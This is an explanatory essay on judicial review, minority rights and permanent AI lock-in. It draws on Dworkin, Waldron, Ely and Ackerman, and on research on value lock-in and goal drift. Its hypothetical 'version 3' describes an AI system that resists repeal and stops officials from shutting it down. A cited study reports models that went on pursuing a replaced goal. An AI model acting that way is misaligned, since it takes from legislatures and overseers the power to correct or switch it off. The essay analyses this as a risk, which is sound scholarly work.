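# Judicial review and entrenched rights as protection for minorities against permanent majority decisions about AI

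## Judicial review, entrenched rights and AI lock-in explained

Democracies differ over whether courts should be able to overrule an elected legislature to protect rights. If a majority can make a decision about artificial intelligence (AI) that no later majority can reverse, a new form of the question is whether courts, or a bill of rights that is hard to amend, should be able to block that decision when it would permanently override a minority. The legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Jeremy Waldron disagreed about the general power of judges to overrule legislatures, but they were arguing about matters such as abortion and racial segregation, on which a later legislature or court could still change course.

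### Judicial review and bills of rights

Judicial review of legislation is the power of courts to test laws passed by an elected legislature against protected rights. It differs from review of the executive, where a court asks whether an official had legal authority to act. Almost everyone accepts that courts may hold officials to the law, but people disagree about whether courts may do something similar to the legislature. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, distinguishes a strong form of judicial review of legislation from a weak one.

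Under strong review, a court can refuse to apply a statute or can change its effect. Later courts follow the ruling, so the statute loses its force even if its text stays on the books. Some European courts can also remove the text. In Massachusetts, for example, the state's highest court ruled in November 2003 that limiting marriage licenses to a man and a woman violated the due process and equal protection guarantees of the state constitution. Same-sex couples began to marry there the following May, although the legislature had never voted for it.

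Under weak review, a court can declare a law incompatible with rights, but the legislature has the last word. British courts have this power under the Human Rights Act 1998. A declaration of incompatibility leaves the statute in force and does not bind the parties to the case. It allows a minister to amend the law through a fast-track procedure, but the minister may decline to do so.

Courts mostly review a law after it has taken effect, when somebody brings a case, but a few can give an opinion beforehand. After the Massachusetts court's ruling on same-sex marriage, the state's senators asked the same judges whether a civil unions bill would satisfy the ruling, and in 2004 the judges answered that it would not. The timing of review is mostly a matter of convenience for an ordinary law, but if nobody can undo a law once it is in force, a ruling that comes afterwards may be worth very little.

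A bill of rights lists the protections against which judges test laws. It can give judges little power and be easy to change. New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act 1990 requires courts to prefer any reading of a statute that fits the listed rights, but they must still apply the statute if no such reading exists. Parliament could repeal the Act by a simple majority.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority. The standard example is the United States Constitution. An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states, so a bare majority cannot repeal a constitutional right. Entrenchment and strong review reinforce each other because a court can set aside a law that violates a right, and a bare majority cannot respond by rewriting that right.

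### The counter-majoritarian difficulty

The standard objection to judicial review is that it can defeat what an elected majority has decided. Alexander Bickel, an American constitutional scholar, called the problem of reconciling this power with democracy the counter-majoritarian difficulty in his 1962 book *The Least Dangerous Branch*. When the Supreme Court declares a statute unconstitutional, he wrote, it "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people of the here and now" (reprinted in The American Prospect, 2005). In *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty*, Friedman (1998) asks: if democracy means that government responds to the popular will, how can anyone justify a branch whose members do not answer to the people and can overturn what the people decide?

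Anyone who wants judges to have the power to strike down unjust laws has to accept that they will also have it in cases where their decisions now look wrong. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, holding that it interfered with freedom of contract. Waldron counts about 170 labour statutes that state and federal courts struck down in the *Lochner* era. The Supreme Court used the same power against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), and few people today wish it had deferred to the legislatures of the segregating states.

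Legal scholars have spent six decades trying to reconcile judicial review with majority rule. Chemerinsky (2012), in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, thinks the effort is misguided and cannot succeed. Either way, errors by both courts and legislatures could be corrected. A legislature that passes an unjust law can repeal it, and the Supreme Court abandoned the *Lochner* approach in 1937, after which legislatures could regulate working hours again. That correction took more than thirty years, and many workers were harmed in the meantime.

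### How advanced AI could lock in a set of values

Lock-in means that some feature of society, such as its governing values, is very likely to persist for a very long time whatever later people want. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest account of how AI might produce it. Under the paper's definition, there is notable uncertainty before a lock-in event about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards.

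The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it is often unclear whose ability to make the change should count. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) suggests another reason to avoid it. Rulers might be able to revise their values but never do so, and the result for anyone living under them would be the same as if they couldn't.

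The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would let an institution preserve a set of values exactly, act on them competently, and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

Preservation is the most straightforward part. Readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a case they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store an entire artificial mind that had learned the charter in detail, and ask it about the new case. If the institution keeps several copies of the data and goes by the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Redundancy can also correct errors in computation. A calculation of *w* operations needs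 on the order of *w* log *w* operations once it includes error correction, so the overhead per operation only doubles between a calculation of a million steps and one of a trillion. Keeping copies in many different places protects against earthquakes and fires.

Carrying the values out is harder. Every government so far has depended on soldiers, police and clerks who have their own desires and can refuse orders. AGI systems could replace them if developers solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban competitors. It could then run checks that would be too slow and expensive for a company in a race. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence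 Explosion* that, once alignment is solved, a regime would find permanent loyalty significantly easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones.

Even a well-aligned system might change its values as it learns, which researchers call drift. Under the proposals, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each difficult decision, before it has had time to drift, and brief it on the facts. Copies with little exposure to the outside world could supervise those with more. If drift is random, many copies could judge the same question separately, and the majority answer would stand. If a particular argument kept destabilizing the systems, the institution could keep them away from it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical inquiry or technological progress altogether.

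The remaining source of change is disruption from outside the system. States have fallen to invaders and coups, and they have changed course when a leader died or a new technology favoured new values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that each of these causes could cease to be a threat to a regime. AGI systems do not age. A coup needs the cooperation, or at least the inaction, of the regime's essential supporters, and aligned AI supporters would provide neither. Surveillance would be cheap. In 2022, hardware with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's already rented for about ten dollars an hour, so a much richer society could assign an AI watcher to every citizen. The researchers conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions,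 and perhaps trillions, of years.

They note that the designers of an institution that can suppress any revolt could still let citizens change it by voting. Designers can decide separately whether an institution can be overthrown by force and whether it can be changed by vote.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible. They do not claim that it is likely or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution that they themselves could not later change. They also do not treat all lock-in as bad, since people might reasonably want to make some basic human rights permanent. They regard their arguments about preservation and disruption as solid but are less certain about faithful execution, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They put the probability that it is feasible for a society to stay stable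 over trillions of years at 20% or more.

No current law anywhere has this effect. The argument depends on AI that can do all of a government's essential work and reliably keeps the goals its designers gave it, and no government has such a system.

### Doubts about feasibility

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known sceptic. His review of an earlier book by MacAskill, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), pointed out that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change greatly. Software never dies either, but programmers keep altering it and it decays when they stop. This is a good reply to anyone who infers lock-in from the fact that software can run forever, but it is weaker against Finnveden and colleagues, whose institution would deliberately restore its decision-makers to their original state, which no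 firm or city can do with its staff. Still, nobody has built such an institution, and the burden of proof is on those who think it would work.

Experiments on current AI agents give some sense of how drift happens. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents were told to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund, then received thirty rounds of news and messages pushing them to favour low-emission companies instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini held to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. This could make lock-in harder to maintain, because a system that ran public services for decades would constantly work from its predecessors' records. Installing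 a fresh copy of the original system is less of a safeguard if the copy starts by reading records that a drifted system compiled.

In the same study, however, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions partway through, from profit to low emissions, and two of the models consistently failed to adopt the new goal and kept pursuing the old one. So an AI system may also keep pursuing a goal after the people in charge have replaced that goal. A legislature that amended its instructions to such a system could not assume that the system was following the new ones.

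Two studies from November 2026 looked at models that can edit their own instructions. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions and found that stated commitments to honesty, clarity and curiosity survived, in one run for about a hundred rounds. This is evidence only about what the instructions say, since a model can keep its stated values and still behave differently. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short value statements and, in their main experiment, restored the original wording before every session. When the agents could revise the statements, the differences in performance between the value sets narrowed. This is only indirect evidence of drift, but it suggests that distinct values may need someone to keep restoring them. None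 of these tests ran for nearly as long as the periods that matter here, and none involved an institution determined to prevent change.

Lock-in might also happen without any such determination. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses mathematical models to study how social norms evolve in a population that uses AI frequently. It identifies value lock-in as a risk when developers align AI to people's values and then do not let it adapt as those values change. On this account, the danger comes from systems that keep following values a majority once held.

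Rival powers are the other main obstacle to lock-in. Hanson can easily imagine a world of many competing immortals, and doubts that any one of them would take over. The million-year claim by Finnveden and colleagues depends on most of the world's powers agreeing, which is a very demanding condition. The Forethought essay notes that a single country could still entrench values within its own borders. Those values could last indefinitely if the country came to dominate the others, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no outsider could dislodge it. Otherwise a stronger neighbour might end the arrangement.

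Much of this disagreement is about spans of time that don't matter to a claim of right. If a person's children grow up under a law that nobody can repeal, it is little help that the law will probably fail within a thousand years. For a minority inside one country, fifty years would be long enough to matter, and the doubts about drift and foreign rivals are much less reassuring over fifty years than over a million.

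### The example statute

A hypothetical law helps show what each argument about judicial review implies. Suppose a legislature, backed by 60% of voters, puts an AI system in charge of schools, welfare benefits and policing. The system follows a charter of values the legislature approved. It decides what schools teach, who qualifies for benefits and on what conditions, and which offences the police pursue first.

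The other 40% of voters oppose the law, including most of a religious community that makes up 8% of the population. If its members vote at the same rate as everyone else, they are at most a fifth of the losing side. They have more at stake than a lost vote, because the charter will govern how their children are taught. Both sides believe in religious freedom but disagree about what it requires. The community's members say that the law violates their religious freedom, while supporters reply that the charter treats every faith alike and that a common education protects children.

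Version 1 is ordinary except for the technology. The legislature can repeal the law at will, so a new majority can switch off the system and give the work back to human officials. The community may suffer for some years, but it can look for allies among the rest of the 40% and try again at the next election.

In version 2, repeal is just as legal but would be very disruptive. The government has let go the teachers, caseworkers and officers who did this work, and few people remember how the old arrangements ran. Switching off the system would leave benefits unpaid for months and police stations without staff, so a majority that regretted the law might well keep it. This is hardly lock-in on Ord's wording, since change is far from impossible. It could be lock-in on the definition that Finnveden and colleagues use, if the disruption makes repeal improbable enough. Version 2 does not depend on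 AGI either, because a government can come to rely heavily on much less capable systems.

In version 3, the system enforces the law against repeal. It treats any attempt to repeal the law or disconnect the system as a breach of the charter, and it controls the police. If a later legislature votes for repeal, the system keeps operating and stops the officials who come to shut it down, even if 90% of voters want it gone, including people who supported the law at the start. This version resembles the AI-enforced constitution that the Forethought essay describes, but it is limited to a single national law. It is the only version that needs technology nobody yet has. The system's control of the police removes the ordinary means of putting a repeal into effect, and its control of the schools weakens a slower source of change, the arrival of new generations with different views.

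A country could end up with version 3 without openly choosing it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could start with modest stability and add more as its technology improved, perhaps with no single moment when lock-in happened. The Forethought essay uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a similar process, in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and so on. The legislature might pass version 1 in good faith, come to depend on the system, which would turn version 1 into version 2, and then give the system power to defend itself against sabotage. One clause in a long security bill might determine whether repeal counts as sabotage.

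## Which minorities could claim protection

Most opponents of the example statute have only lost a policy argument, while the religious community has more at stake. A court with the power to protect minorities would need a way to tell these groups apart.

### Decisional and topical minorities

Waldron distinguishes two meanings of "minority". The decisional minority is everyone who voted for the losing side. The topical minority is everyone whose rights or interests the decision is about, however they voted. A hearing person who votes for sign-language teaching in schools and loses is in the decisional minority but not the topical one, which consists of deaf people.

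Waldron argues that losing a vote is not tyranny, even for members of a topical minority, the group whose rights are at issue. People can be mistaken about what rights they have, and the majority may have been correct. Someone who alleges tyranny has to show that the decision wrongly denied a right and that the right was theirs. Waldron thinks "tyranny of the majority" fits best when the topical minority is also the group that loses the vote, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and black legislators lose. He finds this surprisingly rare in the disputes that reach American courts. Men and women take both sides on abortion, and so do black and white Americans on affirmative action. His case against judicial review assumes that the two groups do not regularly coincide, and he accepts that it fails where they do.

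These definitions do not depend on how long a decision lasts. A wrongful law can be tyrannical even if it stands for only a year, and permanence does not make a law tyrannical if it wrongs nobody. But duration affects whether the victims can do anything about a wrongful law, a question to which American constitutional lawyers have paid more attention.

### Discrete and insular minorities

The main theory of which minorities can claim judicial protection began with the Supreme Court case *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938). A 1923 federal law made it a crime to ship skimmed milk mixed with non-milk fat between states. A company that sold the mixture complained, according to the National Constitution Center's summary, that the law interfered unreasonably with its business and was meant to protect established milk producers. The justices had given up the *Lochner* approach only a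 year earlier, and they upheld the law. But in the opinion's fourth footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested where judges might still examine legislation more closely.

Stone listed three situations that might call for stricter judicial review. A law might appear to breach a specific prohibition in the Constitution. It might restrict the political processes that ordinarily lead to the repeal of bad laws, such as voting or the spread of information. Or "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might stop these processes from protecting such minorities. He left open whether courts should apply stricter review in the second and third.

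The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely turned the footnote into a general theory in his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that judges should leave most choices about values to elected politicians and step in when the political process breaks down. In one kind of breakdown, incumbents block the channels of political change to stay in power. In the other, everyone can speak and vote, but the majority's representatives keep disadvantaging a minority out of hostility, or because prejudice blinds them to the interests they share with it. This theory offers a reply to the counter-majoritarian difficulty, since a court that corrects a breakdown can claim to be helping democracy work.

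Critics have doubted that judges can do this without imposing their own values. Dorf (2004), in *Putting the Democracy in Democracy and Distrust*, reports that Laurence Tribe and Ronald Dworkin thought Ely's approach involved as many controversial value judgments as its rivals. Dorf himself thinks the number of clauses about offices and elections does not show that majority rule is the Constitution's central value. He thinks Ely's theory has lasted mainly because its readers already believe in democracy.

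Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, argued that the footnote picks out the wrong groups. He compared two groups, each with 12% of the population, one living in close communities and the other scattered. The close group has political advantages that the scattered one lacks. Its members find it harder to free ride, which means benefiting from a campaign while others do the work, because neighbours notice who has not helped and contributing is a way of showing loyalty. Organizers can reach members through churches and unions and choose leaders whom the members already know. If the group is also concentrated geographically, it may decide the result in 20 or 30 congressional districts.

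Ackerman made a similar point about "discrete", which he took to mean easy for outsiders to identify. Black Americans could not escape prejudice by hiding, so their remaining option was to protest. Gay people in 1985 could often avoid it by keeping their identity secret, so an organizer had to persuade each of them to give up that protection before a campaign could begin. Ackerman concluded that once everyone can take part in politics, anonymous and diffuse groups will often have the stronger complaint. He made an exception for prejudice so intense that other legislators refuse to bargain with a minority's representatives even when they need the votes.

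He also thought that a group's size should matter. A court that corrects unfair bargaining can give a group only what an equally large group without its handicap could expect to win. That might be a lot for a group with 12% of the population, but very little for one with half a percent.

Ackerman and Waldron disagree less than they seem to. Waldron calls a group "insular" when it shares too few interests with outsiders to form coalitions, so a close community with plenty of allies isn't insular in his sense. Ackerman's point still matters for judges, because they can see that a group lives apart much more easily than they can see that it has nobody to bargain with.

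### Persistent minorities

Equal votes can produce very unequal results. Suppose a country holds ten close votes, and a voter's allies change from one subject to the next. She can expect to win about five, and her chance of losing all ten is roughly one in a thousand.

If the country divides into two fixed blocs, with 70% of voters in one and 30% in the other, members of the smaller bloc win none of the ten votes. They always lose because the same people are in the minority every time. If every vote still went 70 to 30 but people changed sides at random, each voter would win about seven.

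The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a theory of what is wrong with this in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He holds that people who disagree about justice can still treat one another as equals in a way everyone can see, by giving each person an equal say and protecting basic liberal rights and an economic minimum. He calls this public equality and considers it the source of a democracy's authority, so a legislature that clearly violates it has no authority for that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy describes how he applies this idea to persistent minorities. People have an interest in correcting others' biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them. A group that always loses can do neither, and everyone can see this, so the society publicly treats its members as inferiors.

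This can happen even when the majority tries hard to treat the minority well, because the two may never agree on what good treatment is. The encyclopedia's example is indigenous peoples within developed societies. This test is wider than Waldron's because it doesn't require showing that a particular decision was wrong. But meeting the test does not by itself justify judicial review. Christiano thinks review is legitimate if courts reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and reliably let other laws stand, and he is not sure that American courts meet that standard.

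### When one vote is permanent

Persistence and insularity are patterns across many votes, but a vote for version 3 of the example statute is the last one on its subject that will have any effect. A group that has won half its votes for decades may lose this one. Its shifting alliances would normally be a good reason to leave its protection to ordinary politics, but after that loss they can't help it on this subject. If one of the ten close votes in the example is permanent, the voter with changing allies has an even chance of losing it, however well she does in the other nine.

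Ackerman's principle of minority acquiescence holds that minorities in a democracy are supposed to lose, even when they are certain they are right, but remain free to use all their influence to win over a future majority. Version 1 keeps both parts of this bargain, while Version 3 requires the losers to acquiesce but removes their chance to win later.

Counting each year under the law as a new defeat would make these losers a persistent minority under the existing definitions after a single vote. But it would include all of the 40%, even people who merely preferred human officials and whom the charter never harms. It would also miss cases where the people stuck with the law become a majority, such as when 90% of voters want repeal and cannot have it. Ackerman thought lawyers had neglected this sort of case. He imagined a state where black citizens made up 75% of the electorate and an all-white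 legislature still passed laws against interracial marriage. He considered this an easier case for finding a defect in democracy than any involving a minority.

Stone's second situation, a law that restricts the processes leading to repeal, fits version 3 much better than his third. The precedents he cited concerned voting, publishing, political organization and peaceful assembly. Version 3 leaves people free to do all of these things but prevents the result from taking effect. It would be odd for a judge to look closely at a law that makes repeal harder but not at one that makes it impossible. Ackerman accepted this part of the footnote, and Ely's worry about blocked channels is much the same. A challenger who relied on the second situation would not need to belong to any particular minority.

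The protection would be narrow, though. A court could strike out the provisions that let the system resist repeal, but the religious community would still live under the charter until it found a majority to change it. The protection would probably not cover Version 2 at all, because the obstacle to repeal there is practical, not legal.

### Religious and disabled minorities

The religious community comes close to meeting several of the definitions. Most of its members voted against the statute, so the topical minority falls largely within the decisional one. But most of the losing side comes from outside the community, and a group with so many allies is not insular in Waldron's sense. Whether it has suffered tyranny depends on whether the charter violates religious freedom, which is disputed. The community would fit Christiano's test better if it had a long record of losing on education and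 family life, but a single defeat doesn't establish that.

The community could also argue that it has more at stake than other voters. Christiano holds that equal votes are particularly fair where people have roughly equal stakes, but he means stakes in how the whole society develops, since almost every law affects some people more than others. Under version 3, a single law comes closer to shaping the whole society, because the system runs the schools, the police and the benefits office indefinitely. Ackerman's points about organization also apply here. Under version 1, close ties within congregations could help the community win the next election. Under version 3, those ties could not bring about repeal, and schools run on the charter might gradually weaken them.

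Some minorities, such as disabled people whom an automated benefits system scores wrongly, may never have lost a vote. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026, first published in 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. Her funds from Medicaid, a public health programme, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court found that the system gave no information about the factors it used and no individual reasons for its result. People in her situation are a topical minority. They are also diffuse in Ackerman's sense, because each deals with the agency separately and may not know that others have been treated the same way.

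Katyal argues that three trends together call for the kind of protection Stone and Ely had in mind: private contractors increasingly make government decisions, agencies use AI to predict how people will behave, and agencies rely on automated results. Groups missing from the training data may get worse decisions, much as groups without political representation may get worse laws. The comparison is loose, because a developer who selects a dataset is not a majority of voters, and the errors can fall on people who usually win elections. But it draws attention to people who lose something important without any public decision they could have opposed.

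She proposes independent review and due process, meaning notice, reasons and a chance to object. She would separate the reviewer from the system under review, as European data protection law does when it requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. For people who cannot sue under existing law, she proposes quasi-judicial bodies. She also cites a case in which Houston teachers challenged a secret algorithm that rated their performance and had led to twelve dismissals. Experts who saw the source code concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The court held that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy, and the parties later settled.

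Katyal comes nearest to the problem of permanence when she warns that a system trained on past decisions can perpetuate old inequalities. An agency can end this by retraining the system or no longer using it, and her remedies assume that somebody can do so. Version 3 might pass every check for discrimination even though the law would be impossible to repeal. The charter treats all faiths alike, the system could give reasons for each decision, and auditors might find that it made no more mistakes about one group than another. Independent review could catch the permanence only if it took place before the system started and the reviewer had to ask whether anyone could switch it off. So Katyal's proposals would help the woman in West Virginia more than they would help the religious community under version 3.

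### Worried majorities and outvoted developers

In the United States, people who want slower AI progress appear to be a majority rather than a minority in need of protection. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held that view in February, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans considered progress too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported more concern than excitement.

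These polls do not show that most Americans oppose building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), since a person can want slower progress without wanting a ban. If opponents are a majority, however, they are neither a decisional minority, because they have not lost a vote, nor a topical one, because the decision would affect everyone. Their problem is more likely the one Ackerman saw in the history of tariffs, where a diffuse majority paid the cost because a few well-organized interests cared more. Judges who can only strike down laws can do little for a majority whose legislature has failed to pass one.

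If a legislature voted narrowly to fund and authorize superintelligence, opponents of the decision could lose once and have no later chance to reverse it. They would have supporters in every party and no history of isolation. Any right they claimed would belong equally to the people who had voted in favor.

AI developers might be outvoted by a public that wants restrictions. They would fit Waldron's description of coinciding minorities better than any other group considered here, since they would be both the people voting against the restrictions and the people restricted. They would still have to show that the law violated a right and did more than reduce their profits. The company in *Carolene Products* made a similar complaint about its business and lost. AI companies can also pay for lobbyists and lawyers, and Ackerman regarded the political influence of wealth as a clearer defect in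 democracy than the weakness of insular groups.

Under an ordinary restriction, the developers could still argue for repeal as the technology changed. If the public instead adopted a ban that an AI system enforced against every later legislature, the developers could object on the same grounds as opponents of the charter, and so could anyone else who might later want to lift the ban. A rule that protects the possibility of repeal would therefore favour neither side in the dispute over AI.

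### People not yet born

A permanent law affects future people, who cannot vote on it. This matters less for ordinary legislation, because they can repeal whatever they dislike once they are old enough to vote, but under version 3 they could not. If the voting age is 18, fifty years after the vote nobody under 68 would have voted on the law that governed their schools and policing.

The phrase "discrete and insular" hardly applies to future people, and nobody is prejudiced against them. They are more like resident foreigners, who live under laws they cannot vote on. Ackerman excluded resident foreigners from his criticism of the footnote because he thought the case for protecting people who are shut out of politics was sound. But a foreign resident can tell a court what she wants, while a judge acting for future people would have to guess. Future people will also disagree with one another,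 and some may be glad of the charter, partly because schools run under it will have helped form their opinions.

Ely's theory gives judges a role in protecting people who lack a voice in the legislature. Katyal describes this role as standing in those people's place to work out how a decision affects them. A judge doing this for future generations could say with some confidence only that they are likely to want the power to act on whatever they come to think about religion or education. That is a reason to keep repeal possible, but it doesn't help the judge decide what schools should teach in the meantime.

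## Dworkin's case for limiting majorities by rights

Ely would let judges keep the political process open, but he left most disputes about religion and personal morality to the voters. Ronald Dworkin thought Ely's kind of argument was right but should go further. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), he argued that many more rights are part of democracy itself, so a court that enforces them against a majority does not make government less democratic. He restated the argument in *Freedom's Law* (1996), which Waldron quotes at length and attacks in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*. If Dworkin is right, a minority that asks a court to block a permanent law about AI is asking it to protect democracy, even if 60% of voters chose the law.

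The argument has four steps:

1. In a democracy the people act together as a group, and their decisions are more than a count of individual preferences.
2. A majority's decision binds someone only if that person is a member of the group.
3. Nobody is a member without a part in the group's decisions, a stake in them and some independence from them.
4. Enforcing those conditions therefore costs democracy nothing, whoever does it.

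### What it means for a people to govern

Dworkin thought the deeper worry about judicial review is that a constitution limits what a majority may do, even when the courts are working well. People often object that nobody elects the judges, but he thought this missed the point. Nobody elects the American defense secretary either, and the secretary can do more damage in a week than a judge can in a lifetime.

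Dworkin separates two kinds of constitutional provision. Structural provisions set up the government, for example by fixing who may vote and when elections take place. Disabling provisions, such as the American Bill of Rights, forbid the government to do certain things. Structural provisions are not undemocratic merely because a bare majority cannot change them. If they set up democratic institutions, Dworkin says, democracy gains when the majority of the day cannot rewrite them to "solidify its power and prevent different majorities from forming in the future". He makes this point in passing, as an obvious one, and moves on to the disabling provisions, which are the ones people dispute.

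Ely had shown that some disabling provisions help democracy function. A ban on censorship limits the majority, but elections depend on it, because voters can't express what they want through an election if officials control what they hear. Ely could not make the same argument for religious freedom or the ban on cruel punishments. Dworkin thought the argument did extend to them, because he had a different idea of how a people governs.

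Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of collective action. In statistical action, each person acts for himself and the group's action is only the sum of what its members do, as when currency traders drive up the price of the yen. In communal action, each person intends to contribute to what the group does and shares in its success or failure, as musicians do when they play a symphony. If democracy is statistical, government by the people means government by the majority, and any limit on the majority is a loss. If it is communal instead, the people who govern include those who voted against the decision.

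Dworkin prefers the communal reading mainly because he cannot find a good defence of the statistical one. A majority may be the best judge of whether to build a baseball stadium or an ice rink, since the answer depends on what people want. It has no such advantage in judging whether capital punishment is right. He also does not think majority rule follows from an ideal of equal political power. A dictator's subjects have equal power because they have none, while in any representative system a member of Congress has far more power than an ordinary voter. Under an ideal of equal influence, it would be a defect for some citizens to be more persuasive than others. People rightly object to a billionaire's influence, but he thinks that is because wealth is unfairly distributed.

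*Freedom's Law* adds an argument about self-government, which a 1996 essay in Boston Review reconstructs. One voter among millions has almost no control over a national decision such as one on abortion. A colonial governor who decided the matter alone might leave her more control over her own life than the voters would. So if democracy makes her self-governing, it must be because she belongs to a people that governs itself. She can sensibly regard its decisions as her own, even those she voted against, only if its other members treat her as a member too.

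Dworkin recognized that talk of a people acting as one can sound sinister. He defends only what he calls integrated collective action, in which members share responsibility for what the group does but judge for themselves whether it did well, as the players in an orchestra do. He contrasts this with monolithic action, in which the group does the judging as well. In a theocratic despotism, his example of the monolithic kind, anyone with an independent opinion is a rebel, even if he agrees with the regime.

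The Boston Review essay questions whether the orchestra shows anything about a collective agent, since one can describe the whole performance by saying what each player does and intends. But Dworkin says that communal action depends on attitudes that individuals share, and he denies believing in a super-person called the people. His argument requires only that someone may reasonably disown a group's decisions if the group does not treat her as a member.

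### Participation, stake and independence

Participation means that each person has a role that can make a difference to political decisions, and that nobody limits this role because of assumptions about the person's worth or talent. Dworkin says he could not sanely consider himself a member of the Berlin orchestra if he never played in it, even if the musicians agreed to call him one. An orchestra can give its conductor special power because of his talent, but a democracy may not give citizens special power for that reason. Participation therefore requires roughly equal votes. The United States Senate gives voters in small states extra weight, but it does so for historical reasons that express no contempt for anyone. Participation also requires free speech, because a citizen who may only vote yes or no after the debate has very little part in the decision.

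The condition of stake requires collective decisions to reflect equal concern for every member's interests. Dworkin's example is German responsibility for Nazi crimes. Germans who opposed Hitler may still feel some responsibility, but it would be absurd for a German Jew to feel any, because the nation had not treated Jews as members.

If this condition required a country to be fully just before it counted as democratic, no country would be a democracy. Dworkin therefore asks only that a community accept equal concern as an abstract requirement, and that some good-faith interpretation of it could justify most of the community's arrangements. He thinks utilitarianism, which judges policies by total welfare, is a poor account of equal concern, but a society whose members widely believed in it and whose laws followed it would still meet the condition. A society whose majority kept everything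 for itself and cared nothing for a racial minority would fail the condition, even if everyone had a vote.

Independence means that the government must not dictate what citizens think about politics, morality or how to live. The conductor may decide how the players perform a piece, but not what they think of his decision. A government may try to persuade people, but it may not use "coercive or hidden or indirect means" to shape their convictions. The community becomes monolithic if the government tries to shape all of them, and if it tries to eliminate only certain beliefs that it considers wrong, it shuts the people who hold them out of the community. Independence lets Dworkin include religious freedom, which Ely had to leave out, among the conditions of democracy.

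Dworkin thinks independence protects some conduct as well as belief. The community may forbid an act that harms other people, as long as the person remains free to argue that the decision was wrong and should be reversed. But when the supposed harm is mainly to the value of the person's own life, a ban interferes with judgment as much as censorship would. Assuming that a fetus is not a person under the constitution, he thinks a flat ban on abortion burdens women, especially poor women, so heavily that it threatens their equal stake. He also thinks that defending the ban by appealing to the community's right to set moral standards for everyone contradicts independence. He adds that even if such laws are inconsistent with democracy, they are not necessarily unconstitutional.

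### What this allows judges to do

In *Freedom's Law* Dworkin says that democracy neither requires nor forbids giving judges the last word. He thinks a country should give it to whichever institution is likely to decide correctly and secure stable compliance, which in some countries may be the legislature. Waldron reports his example of a law against burning the flag. If a court rightly strikes down the law for violating a condition of democracy, the country becomes more democratic. If the court is wrong, democracy suffers, but no more than when a legislature makes a similar mistake that nobody corrects. In the earlier lecture, too, Dworkin accepts that the framers of a constitution and the courts that interpret it may misunderstand what democracy requires.

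The claim that judicial review involves no loss of self-government applies only when courts enforce the conditions of democracy. Dworkin concedes that if experts could replace the legislature's income tax with a fairer one, the country would lose some self-government however good the tax was. A court also may not enforce its own view of equal concern. It should leave alone any decision that reflects a good-faith attempt to show equal concern, and intervene when a decision reflects prejudice or partisanship.

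### The example statute under the three conditions

Version 1, which the legislature can repeal at will, meets the condition of participation. Before the AI system took over the schools, benefits and policing, everyone could vote and argue, and everyone can still campaign for repeal. Version 1 probably also meets the condition of stake. The charter is meant to treat every faith alike, so it looks like a good-faith interpretation of equal concern, and a court following Dworkin should not overturn it even if members of the religious community think it badly mistaken.

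Independence is harder to settle, because it depends on what the charter contains and how the system applies it. Lessons that present the charter's values openly and let pupils question them look like persuasion. A rule that cut off a family's benefits unless the children gave up religious instruction would be coercive. A system that planned every lesson in the country could also shape beliefs covertly, for instance by leaving out arguments that tended to make pupils doubt the charter. Dworkin's lecture is about citizens and does not discuss how far schools may shape children's opinions, so its argument gives the community no clear answer.

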